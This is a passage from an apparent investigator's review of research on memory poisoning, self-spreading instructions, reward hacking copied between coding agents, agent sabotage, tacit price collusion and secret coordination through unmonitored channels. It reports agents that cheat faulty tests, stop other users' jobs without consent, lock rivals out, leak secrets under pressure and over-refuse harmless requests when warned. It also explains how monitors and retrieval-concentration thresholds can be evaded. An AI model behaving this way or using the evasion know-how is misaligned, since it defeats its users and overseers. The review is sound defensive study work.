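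The five models in these experiments had at most about 20 billion parameters, but later work suggests that the problem is not limited to small models. *MemoryDojo* tested GPT-5.6-Luna and other models on 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with one poisoned tool result in each. All five memory systems it compared were vulnerable, and tailoring the poisoned text to the memory system raised attack success by a further 2% to 31%. In *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned memories shifted the responses of ten agents towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Sanitising the memories reduced this to 27%, but the rate was still 37% at the hardest of three levels. Text that reached memory from tools or other agents did more damage than text from users, so those channels deserve attention first.

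These benchmarks are recent. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions.

### Traces left by earlier attacks

Earlier methods of poisoning memory leave different evidence. *AgentPoison* (2024) used a trigger, a phrase optimised so that any request containing it would retrieve the planted record, so an investigator can look for wording that appears across the failing requests but not in normal ones.

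*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack in which the attacker only sends the agent ordinary requests and the agent itself stores the harmful records. The records should therefore match requests from a particular account. MINJA reportedly got records into memory over 95% of the time and changed the agent's behaviour over 70% of the time on most datasets. However, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that these results came largely from idealised settings.

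In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted false memories of successful tasks in which the agent had skipped safety checks. The agent then imitated the remembered behavior on similar tasks. According to Ahad and colleagues, about ten such records out of 110 accounted for roughly 48% of what the agent retrieved. An investigator can compare the remembered successes with the run logs, since a success without a matching run must have come from another source.

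*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticizes many earlier attacks for requiring direct access to the memory store or to a user's credentials. The attack in the board-report case required only access to an upload form, and it leaves no record unless the company logs uploads.

Backups can help show when memory was poisoned. To tell the original poisoned entries from later copies, Yang and colleagues compared memory snapshots from before and after the session in which the agent encountered the poisoned text. An investigator with access to daily backups can do something similar. If the suspect text is in today's store but was absent 90 days ago, the investigator can check the backup from the middle of that period and keep halving the interval. About seven checks will find the day the text was added, provided that nobody removed and restored it in between.

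### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Companies are already trying to poison AI memory for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 different prompts that told the assistant to remember a company, for example as a trusted source. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages, which opened the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in.

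Microsoft's report describes 31 companies that were doing the poisoning and does not mention anyone retraining a model in response. Ahad and colleagues describe the companies' role correctly in their review of earlier work, but in their discussion they treat the data as evidence of 31 organisations repeatedly retraining a model while the attack continues.

The findings also concern attempts, and Microsoft notes that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour. The targets were the personal memories of individual users' assistants, not a store shared by several agents. The report is good evidence that ordinary businesses will try to plant instructions in AI memory, but it provides little evidence of how often they succeed. For detection, Microsoft recommends searching email and chat logs for links that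 open an AI assistant with words such as "remember" or "trusted source" in the prompt.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists memory poisoning as AML.T0080. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software risks, includes it as ASI06 in its top ten for AI agents. Companies can use these codes to report incidents consistently, but the codes do not help an investigator decide whether poisoning caused a given leak.

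### Instructions that spread between agents

A planted policy has no effect until an agent retrieves it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied text that also persuades agents to pass it on. In one experiment, six coding agents shared a workspace, and the researchers gave one of them a belief and an instruction to spread it by direct message. After 30 turns, a language-model judge read each agent's memory file and counted the agent as infected if the file clearly advocated the belief. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than harmless ones. For example, the belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

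A second experiment connected agents in pairs and wiped their context after each session, so the text could persist only in their files. One of these files loaded automatically into the agent's system prompt. When the text was in that file, infected agents passed it on in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% when it was in another file. An investigator should therefore check automatically loaded files first.

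A paragraph in the startup file warning about self-spreading ideas was enough to prevent infection in these tests, even after the researchers tried to optimise the spreading text to overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the instructions. Text alone also failed to spread through a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited at present. Their agents often had little else to do and could edit their own system prompts, which probably made spreading easier than it would be in many workplaces. However, the researchers optimised the text mainly for two models, so a more determined attacker might do better.

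Warnings can make agents less useful, however. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them instructions that would cause an explosion. General safety warnings raised the share of simulations without an explosion from 77% to about 87%, but reduced the agents' acceptance of harmless, unusual requests from 87% to between 52% and 61%. Giving agents a false memory of having resisted a similar attack raised the share without an explosion to 90% and left acceptance almost unchanged at 88%. The study used older OpenAI models, so the size of this trade-off may have changed. Anyone who adds a warning should still measure its effect on normal work.

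Poisoned memory is harder to clean up when the text in it spreads itself. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that operators may have to reset most infected agents at once, because any that remain could infect the others again. The most successful texts included instructions to copy them word for word, so the copies are easy to find with an exact search. In other chains of transmission, the original belief faded after several steps, but the instruction to pass something on survived. A search should therefore cover that instruction as well as the original topic.

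### Removing documents one at a time

Ahad and colleagues trace a leak to its source with a method they call counterfactual composition testing. It applies the counterfactual rerun to individual documents:

1. Run the pipeline three times with memory unchanged. Stop if fewer than two runs leak, because there is no stable harm to explain.
2. Rank the documents by how often the agents retrieve them.
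3. Remove the highest-ranked document and run the pipeline three more times. If at least two runs are clean, name that document as the cause. Otherwise put it back and try the next one.

Let *H*(*M*) be 1 if most runs with memory *M* leak, and 0 otherwise. The method flags document *d* if *H*(*M*) = 1 and *H*(*M* without *d*) = 0. Its main advantage over a content filter is that it doesn't depend on whether the document looks malicious.

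The researchers tried the method on 25 attacks. One did not leak reliably enough to test, and the method traced 21 of the other 24. The three it missed were the cases, mentioned earlier, in which gpt-oss-20b kept writing patient identifiers. It flagged no documents in 14 benign scenarios. RAGForensics, an earlier tool that evaluates documents by their content, traced none of the attacks.

These figures come from the sixth version of the experiment, after the researchers increased the number of trials for some models and replaced one test document. Earlier versions gave similar results, with 19 to 21 of the 25 attacks traced and at most one false alarm. The sample of benign scenarios is small, so zero false alarms in 14 scenarios is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 19%.

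A leak caused by the model would be a harder test than a scenario in which nothing leaks. Suppose the model leaks in 90% of runs whatever is in memory. If the investigator removes a harmless document, at least two of three runs will be clean with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If the investigator tests nine documents this way, the chance of wrongly blaming at least one is 1 − 0.972⁹, or about 23%. For 91 documents it is 92%. If the rule instead requires three clean runs out of five, these chances fall to about 7% and 54%.

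It helps to keep the list of suspected documents short and to confirm that a document caused the leak by running the system again without it. If the document was not the cause, a system that leaks 90% of the time will almost certainly leak again within the next few runs.

The retrieval log can shorten the list of documents to test. In this pipeline, three agents each made one query and received three documents, so at most nine different documents could have reached them in a session. Removing each of the nine in turn, with five runs per removal and five more with the original memory, takes 50 runs. Testing all 91 documents this way would take 460. If each run took ten minutes, 50 runs would take about eight hours and 460 would take more than three days.

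A document outside the nine may still have contributed by influencing a report that later went into the store. If so, that report should be among the nine, and the investigator can examine the documents its author had retrieved.

Removing documents one at a time fails to identify the source of a leak when two of them carry the same rule. If the investigator removes document A, the agents still follow document B, and vice versa, so the leak occurs in every test. The investigator can instead remove all the suspect documents, then add each one back without the others. The leak will return when either A or B is added. As with any replacement memory, the store should still contain some ordinary documents.

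Adding documents back one at a time has the opposite weakness, because it misses documents that cause a leak only in combination. Suppose document C requires every report to give a "full reference" and document D defines a full reference as one that includes the customer number. Adding back either document alone produces no leak, although removing either one from the full set stops the leak.

| What is in the store | Removing suspects one at a time | Adding suspects one at a time |
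|---|---|---|
| One harmful document | Leak stops when it is removed | Leak returns when it is added |
| Two documents with the same rule | Leak never stops | Leak returns with either |
| Two documents that work only together | Leak stops when either is removed | Leak never returns |

Using both procedures on nine suspects takes 100 runs: five with the original memory, 45 for the single removals, five with all the suspects removed, and 45 for adding them back. The published method stops at the first success, but the investigator should test every suspect. Otherwise the operator might delete C and leave D in the store.

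Testing documents in combination quickly increases the number of runs. Testing all 36 pairs of the nine suspect documents would take another 180 runs, while testing all 4,095 pairs of the 91 documents would take 20,475. Removing documents also changes what the agents retrieve, because lower-ranked documents move up to replace them. If the leak continues after all nine suspect documents are removed, the investigator should check whether the agents are now retrieving another copy of the rule.

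### Looking for documents that every agent retrieves

The removal test can be used only after a leak has happened. Ahad and colleagues also propose retrieval concentration monitoring, which could find planted documents earlier. They assume that a genuine document usually answers one kind of query, whereas a document meant to influence the whole pipeline has to be retrieved by all the agents.

The monitor gives each document *m* a coverage score:

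*C*(*m*) = [1 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × Σ *d*(*qᵢ*, *qⱼ*)

Here *n* is the number of queries, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different queries that both retrieve the document. The distance *d* is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the numerical representations of the two queries, so it is larger when the queries differ more in meaning. Suppose there are three queries and every two of them are 0.75 apart. A document that all three retrieve scores 0.75, one that two retrieve scores 0.25, and one that a single query retrieves scores zero.

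In the test, 18 planted documents scored between 1.48 and 1.54, eight benign documents scored zero, and a threshold of 1.4848 separated them perfectly. But the printed formula cannot give three queries a score above 1.5. If the queries' representations have length 1, the squared length of their sum is 3 plus twice the sum of their three pairwise cosines. A squared length cannot be negative, so the cosines average at least −0.5, and the distances (1 minus each cosine) average at most 1.5.

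The researchers' code may have counted each pair twice. If so, the real average distances were 0.74 to 0.77, which is more plausible. The mistake would not change the ranking of documents, but a company that used the printed formula with the printed threshold would probably never get an alarm.

The threshold also misses documents that only two of the three queries retrieve. Even with double counting, such a document can score at most 1.33. The paper prints results for 37 of its 70 planted documents, and 13 of those came up for only two queries. Each of the 13 still raised the leak rate by 33 percentage points. A lower threshold would catch them, but it might also flag a genuine style guide or data policy that several agents need. Eight benign documents are too few to show how often this would happen, since zero false alarms among eight is consistent with a true rate of up to 31%.

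Ahad and colleagues argue that attackers cannot evade the monitor without defeating their own purpose, because a document with narrower coverage influences fewer agents. They tested this with 25 variants of five planted documents. In 11 variants, coverage fell below the monitor's threshold and the attack stopped working. They report that no variant fell below the threshold and remained effective, but their averages do not fit this claim easily. Among the five variants aimed at a single agent, coverage fell by an average of 1.33. Since each document could lose at most 1.54, losses in only four variants would have lowered the average by at most 1.24, so all five must have lost coverage. The attack stopped working in only four of them, so either the fifth evaded the monitor or its original document had never worked.

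The correlation between lost coverage and lost effectiveness also depended on the choice of documents. It was 0.86 in the final experiment but 0.38 in an earlier version that included a borderline document, which the researchers later replaced. They also concede that their argument covers only single documents. Several narrow documents, each directed at a different agent, could each score low and still affect the whole pipeline together. A high score is therefore a sensible reason to read a document early, but a low score does not show that a document is harmless.

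### Labels that record where a document came from

Recording each document's provenance when it enters the store would make much of this tracing easier. It also avoids judging content, which stricter filters do badly. Ahad and colleagues found that A-MemGuard, a published defence that checks memories by consensus, caught seven of 14 planted documents but blocked eight of ten legitimate regulatory ones.

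The proposed defence, memory-persistent information-flow control, requires two changes to the software. When someone uploads a document from outside, the software labels its entry in the store "external". When an agent later retrieves a labelled document, the software removes any sentences that tell the agent to include a particular field and passes on the rest.

Because the label is part of the stored entry, it survives from one session to the next. FIDES, an earlier system, kept its labels only until the session ended. In a test with 22 planted documents and five models, the persistent labels survived in all 110 combinations, and the defence blocked 107 of the attacks in the second session. FIDES blocked nine, all of which had caused no harm even without a defence.

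The defence did less well in a separate set of 55 tests, where it blocked 38 attacks. It blocked all 24 financial attacks and 13 of 15 health-record attacks on two of the models, but only one of 16 health-record attacks on Mistral-7B and gpt-oss-20b. Ahad and colleagues advise against combining these groups because the failures had a specific cause: these last two models inferred the identifier from clinical vocabulary in earlier outputs. A hospital would still want to know about these failures, and the 107 blocked attacks may have included fewer cases of this kind.

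The label survived in all 55 tests, and the failure was in the step that removes instructions. The labels can therefore help an investigator even where they don't prevent the leak. For example, if only two of nine suspects came from outside, testing those two first takes 15 runs instead of 50. A label would be more useful if it also recorded the account, time and method of upload, because a planted document can come from an employee's account.

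If an agent retrieves an external document and writes a note about it, the store labels the note as internal, even though its content came from outside. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge this gap. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes the same problem with web pages, where the agent's summary looks like a harmless memory of its own. The paper proposes that a trusted monitor outside the agent record the true origin of every item, and that no rewriting be able to increase an item's authority to trigger actions.

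A simple way to apply this idea is to give each new note the lowest trust level of anything the agent had read when writing it. But low-trust labels spread quickly. If one document in ten is external and a session draws nine documents at random, there is a 61% chance that at least one is external, and everything written in that session then counts as external. After a few sessions, a rule that restricts external material would restrict most of the store. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds a similar tradeoff in memory design, where writing and retrieving more freely improves agents' work on long tasks but also gives poisoned text more ways in.

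Investigators can avoid part of this trade-off by keeping a list of sources for each note. They can then trace a rule from the leaking report, through any summaries, to the original upload without having to restrict how agents use the note. The list also shows which other notes drew on that upload, so the operator can check them before returning the store to service.

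## Testing whether the group itself produces the behaviour

Misconduct can continue after an operator restores clean memory, even if the agents have no hidden channel and each behaves well alone. Joining a group changes what an agent reads, which part of the job it does and whose interests it serves.

The basic test is to give the whole job to one agent and compare its violations with the team's. Both conditions need the same model, facts, tools and goals, and wording as similar as possible. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore ran two kinds of single agent alongside their software teams. One received only the task, and the other also received two sentences that made it responsible for the system's safety. Without the second kind, they could have concluded that a safety reminder improved a team's teamwork when it would have made a single agent more careful too.

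Testing a model in a team where nothing goes wrong also helps separate the effect of having teammates from the effect of what they do. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, ran 240 tasks with a model alone, then in an ordinary team, then in a team where a scripted teammate caused a problem, for example by pressing for an unsafe shortcut. They scored each of 18 models only on tasks it could do alone. The models scored 65% to 98% in the ordinary teams, and 20 to 47 percentage points lower when the teammate caused a problem.

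### Copying a teammate's accepted shortcut

Coding agents can pick up a forbidden shortcut from a teammate's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with 20,111 submissions. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular test inputs and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated to pass the faulty test.

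Other agents worked in teams of four or 16 over three rounds. They could open a shared file containing each teammate's code from the previous round. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents whose file contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file contained only honest work.

This comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. Agents were not randomly assigned to see one, and cheats would tend to appear on the problems where cheating was most tempting for everyone. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the file contained. With the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases without the accepted cheat and 86% with it, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 17% and 58%.

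An investigator who compares a team with lone agents on different instructions can wrongly blame the group. In the first round of the team experiment, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. But the team instructions contained an extra sentence explaining that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests, and this sentence produced the first cheating. When Vaid gave it to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it for team agents with an empty file, 4 of 68 did.

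The "accepted" label accounts for part of the copying. The rate fell from 96% to 68% when agents were also told, in one added line, that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But agents can also learn from a cheat how to pass, whatever its label. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat still cheated. Rejecting a bad submission is therefore not enough to stop other agents from cheating if they can still read it.

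*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) found a much smaller average effect from a chat message about cheating. The study used 420 teams, each with one scripted member and three agents working on different coding tasks with a faulty test. When the scripted member stayed silent, 62.9% of agents cheated. When it posted that it had hardcoded the expected answer and that everyone did this, 66.2% cheated. When it posted that it had left the test failing and explained why, 55.7% cheated.

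The small averages combine models that the message could hardly affect with one that it affected strongly. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did and Gemini 3.6 Flash nearly always did. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 78% of cases with a silent teammate, 98% with a cheating one and 45% with an honest one. Most GPT-5.6 Sol agents had written the expected answer into their code before the teammate posted anything, and none of them read the message. An investigator can check the order of events in a real log in the same way. If the first violation came before the agent read its teammate's work, the teammate did not cause it.

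With a silent teammate, the models cheated about as often as they had alone in the researchers' earlier study. Being in a team made little difference until a teammate said something. The file shared with Vaid's agents also contained working code for their own problem, so they received more than a message.

### Responsibility that no agent takes

A team can also do harm when no member sets a bad example. The teams that built the sepsis program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that meets the 95% goal, at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 costs $1,445 per patient on average. The teams gave up more safety in this trade-off than single agents did.

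To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Averaged over five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Once the analysis accounted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers take this as evidence that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap.

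The analysis has two weaknesses. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's final result, which may have biased its reading even though it had to quote evidence. The behaviours also arose spontaneously, so something else about a run could have affected both the testing and the result.

Changing who was responsible for safety gives better evidence. Telling the project manager to make one coding agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped on most models, but unevenly. Adding a safety specification, which the project manager wrote before dividing the work, brought the sepsis teams back into the range of single agents. Having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A shared group chat did not reliably help either.

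In a second task, building a news recommender, the same combination brought teams to within a few points of single agents on every model except Opus 4.6, where teams stayed 8 points behind. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well on this task than on the sepsis task. A model's gap on sepsis also did not predict its gap on news. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on sepsis and the smallest, 3 points, on news. All five models came from Anthropic.

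Sometimes an agent notices the problem and the group carries on anyway. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used two software tasks and ten consulting tasks. The consulting tasks were based on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies. In the consulting teams, agents ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns and then left them out of later emails. The client could therefore receive a proposal that showed no sign of any objection.

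Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, gave team proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for proposals from single agents. The automatic grader also scored single agents higher, partly because they refused more often and it gave every refusal a perfect ethics score. With Claude Opus 4.1, refusals accounted for about a fifth of the grader's gap, which fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale when the researchers removed them.

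### One agent for each user

The members of those teams had a common goal. In many workplaces, each person will have their own agent, and these agents will share a budget or calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of such personal agents, which could exchange messages, with a single coordinator that served every user. The table shows the results for two Claude models.

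| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

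In a fourth setting, group meals and travel bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the team did.

Some of the agents' actions were misconduct, whereas a poor result alone is not. In the computing-budget setting, agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per session. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per session, and Opus 5 agents never did. Sessions with this interference usually achieved more total value than other sessions of the same scenario, so a monitor that tracked only total value would have missed the interference or even rated those sessions as better.

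In the group bookings, a test traced apparent disregard for a user to a simple cause, which was that the software delivered messages late. The special request was sent to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of sessions, but it was in that agent's context at the time of the order in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed sessions. When the software blocked an order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73.1% of reruns.

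They also reran the failed sessions with nothing changed, and 45.5% succeeded. Without this control, a useless remedy would have seemed to fix almost half the failures. When only a lead agent could place orders, 47.4% succeeded, about the same as with no change, although adding a lead had raised the scores of Claude teams in the computing-budget setting.

Communication also had different effects in different settings. Without messages, Opus 5 teams fell from 30% to 7% of the best possible value in the computing-budget setting. In the clinic, they improved from 69.5% to 81.0% without messages, because they could still use shared patient notes. Better results after an investigator switches off a channel therefore do not show that the agents were plotting in it.

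Agents came into open conflict when their users' instructions were incompatible. Anthropic gave three agents running on the same model access to one server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon treated one another's work as deliberate obstruction and began sabotaging one another, for example by disabling accounts and running scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes.

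Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and classified the endings, which included settlements by force, where one agent locked the others out, and truces, where all the agents agreed to a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled, and dozens ran out of time. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

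An investigator can infer little from a truce about how the agents behaved before it. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out first and later reversed the lockout. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents then held a performance contest between the languages, and the agents whose languages lost abandoned their users' instructions. An investigator should read the whole log and add a control in which all three agents receive the same target language. If the sabotage stops, incompatible instructions caused it, and the people who gave them can remove the cause.

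### Prices that rise without an agreement

The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game kept matching prices after the private channel was closed. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level by watching and responding to each other's prices, without an agreement. There may be no message to find, so the investigator has to vary the incentives and what each seller can see.

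*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that set prices repeatedly and never discussed them. When two agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit, their prices settled about 22% above the competitive price. Two agents concerned only with immediate profit settled at the competitive price. When one of the long-run agents had less access to its rival's past prices, the excess fell to 7%. This pattern fits tacit collusion, in which each seller avoids cutting its price because it expects the other to notice and retaliate.

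The excess also fell as the number of patient sellers rose, from 36% with three to 11% with four and 3% with five. But Anthropic's agents colluded in games with three to eight sellers, so a company cannot assume that five agents are enough to keep prices competitive.

An audit of the model and its prompt can miss behaviour that depends on how the agents are set up to interact. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round. Agents moved towards competitive prices when they saw summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated the probabilities with which they chose each price. The two setups differed in several ways, so the result does not show which difference mattered most.

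Small changes in the wording of prompts also affect behaviour. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), agents reached above-competitive prices under each of two prompts, neither of which mentioned collusion. Prices were much higher under the prompt that stressed long-run profit than under the one that pointed out that lower prices can increase sales.

Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion when the sellers run on the same model, because copies of a model often make the same choice independently. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. An investigator can hide rivals' prices from each seller and see whether the prices still match. The investigator can also change one seller's price by hand. If the others follow, they are responding to it; otherwise, the match probably came from their similarity.

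### Agents that resist or report misconduct

Groups also contain agents that refuse to take part. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of tasks that involved resisting unsafe pressure or reporting a teammate's misconduct. Ozer and colleagues found larger differences between developers. After a teammate admitted cheating, the two Claude models mentioned it in 87% to 97% of their final reports to the user, while the other five models did so in at most 20%.

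Models are better at refusing to start a violation than at undoing one. When the leading models took over a session in which a weaker model had already misbehaved, they passed 81% of tasks, compared with 97% when they began the same tasks themselves. In 44 of their 56 failures on coding tasks, the final code still contained the cheat. The new model had often pointed out that the cheat was wrong but kept it anyway.

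Warnings work best before the system has approved the violation. In Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat, and 18 of 84 did so when an honest agent had also posted a warning in the team chat. Once the cheat was labelled "accepted" in the shared file, 82% cheated despite the warning. In another experiment, the shared file held an accepted cheat and a note from an honest agent that had abandoned the task. The note had almost no effect, as 78 of 84 agents copied the cheat with it and 81 of 84 without it.

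Agents can also keep refusing to take part in misconduct while reporting it less often. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on their organisation's collective reward. At least 99% still refused to sign a doctored safety report, but reports to humans declined in two of the study's three scenarios, one about agents taking control from humans and one about a cyberattack.

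### How much the simulations prove

All these results come from simulations, and in many of them researchers planted the first violation. In Vaid's largest networks, which had 256 agents, one planted agent cheated in every round, though a real colleague might be caught or corrected sooner. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

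Planted violations do not explain all of the misconduct. In Vaid's team experiment, live agents produced the first cheats, although the instructions encouraged cheating. Neither Srinivasan and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues planted a violation in their main comparisons, but their software tasks had goals that no program could satisfy together. Paliskara and colleagues made the shared resources too small for everyone. Such designs make conflicts frequent enough to study, so the percentages do not estimate how often ordinary companies will see the same failures. Outside the laboratory, Wu and colleagues report that the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's agents joined the Hugging Face attack partly because they were inclined to help peers.

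Differences between models are a more serious limit. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier Opus 4.7 often copied cheats from teammates' code, Opus 5 did so less often, and GPT-5.5 almost never did. A published result for one model is therefore a reason to test for a mechanism, but the test has to use the model involved in the incident.

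### When the group only reveals a model's tendency

Some apparent group effects come from a tendency that every copy of the model has but that does harm only when many copies act together. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates this case. Nine agents in each group chose between services, and each prompt included a random number, which was the same for all nine agents in one condition and different in the other. The agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups' results differed markedly.

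Suppose each of nine agents chooses service A in a third of runs. If they choose independently, about three will choose A on average, and all or none will rarely do so. If they all react in the same way to the same input, all nine will choose A in a third of runs and none in the rest. Testing one agent at a time would give the same rate in both cases. Testers can settle whether the group itself produces the behaviour by keeping the agents and their inputs the same but changing which agents work together.

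For copied misconduct, the investigator should give a lone agent the same text that the team member read. Vaid came close to this by presenting an accepted cheat either as a teammate's work or as the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents cheated in the first case and 72 of 84 in the second. Most of the effect therefore came from the model's tendency to follow an approved example, even without a teammate. The team still mattered in practice because it showed the agent the example.

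The investigator should also change the model while keeping the team the same. Shen and colleagues combined this with the basic test by running Claude Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5 both alone and in teams. They fitted the equation:

score = *β*₁ × team + *β*₂ × newer model + *β*₃ × (team × newer model)

Each variable is 1 if its condition applies and 0 otherwise. The equation leaves out the baseline score for each task. The team's effect is *β*₁ with the older model and *β*₁ + *β*₃ with the newer one. The table gives these effects on an ethics score that runs from 0 to 1.

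| Task | Effect of the team, Opus 4.1 | Effect of the team, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

In the consulting and sepsis tasks, the harm depended on the combination of team and model, so changing either would have largely prevented it. In the news task, switching to the newer model improved behaviour both alone and in a team, but the team still behaved worse than the model alone by the same margin.

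Teams of newer models do not always perform as well as single agents. In the later study by Srinivasan and colleagues, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 teams scored about 35 points lower than single agents on the sepsis task. The two studies organised their teams differently, which may explain some of the contrast with Opus 4.5.

The absence of a gap between teams and single agents can also be misleading. Shen and colleagues found no general difference between the two with GPT-4.1, but the model's ethics scores were low in both conditions. An investigator who looked only at the difference would rule out the group as the cause and miss the model's own poor behaviour, so a study should also report the lone agent's violation rate.

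## Detecting secret coordination between agents

Switching off a group's communication channels shows whether the misconduct depends on them, but not whether the agents used them to coordinate secretly. The test also misses any channel the investigator does not know about.

Joint behaviour can arise in three ways. Agents may write to one another in plain language on a channel that nobody monitors. They may hide messages in text that their overseers read. Or they may act alike without communicating, because they run on the same model or react to the same information, like the sellers who matched prices without a private channel.

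When agents coordinate in plain language, the main difficulty is finding the channel they use. OpenAI's agents used an unmonitored message board before the Hugging Face intrusion. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) mentions another case, in which 100 agents at Google DeepMind coordinated around an exploit to cheat on an evaluation. An investigator can list every place where one agent can write and another can read, including file names and code comments, and check which of them the logs cover. Monitoring can also miss messages in approved channels. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) studied agents that leaked a secret to a teammate. With one model, 44% of the leaks during development were in the agent's ordinary reply at the end of a turn, which a filter on tool calls does not check.

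Whether silent agreement counts as collusion depends on the definition. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) requires communication. Under its definition, two or more agents collude if they have communicated, directly or through others, each takes a harmful action, and removing some communication would have prevented that action. The paper drops the last condition in practice because a monitor often cannot rerun the system. An investigator with a snapshot can rerun it and should keep the condition.

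### How agents come to coordinate secretly

Secret coordination arises most simply when an operator or attacker tells some agents to work together and hide it. Most detection experiments use such instructions because the researchers then know which agents are colluding.

A teammate can also draw an agent into misconduct. In Raghav's experiments, one agent openly pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as an access token, that its operator had told it never to share. Under this pressure, Qwen3-32B revealed the secret in 66 of 152 episodes. It never did so when the other agent did not ask.

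Motwani and colleagues, who first formalized secret collusion, argue that incentives can also lead agents to collude. Agents also need a shared code. If they cannot agree on one beforehand, they may settle on a focal point, a choice that stands out to each of them without discussion. This is probably easier for copies of one model than for different models, because the same choices stand out to each copy.

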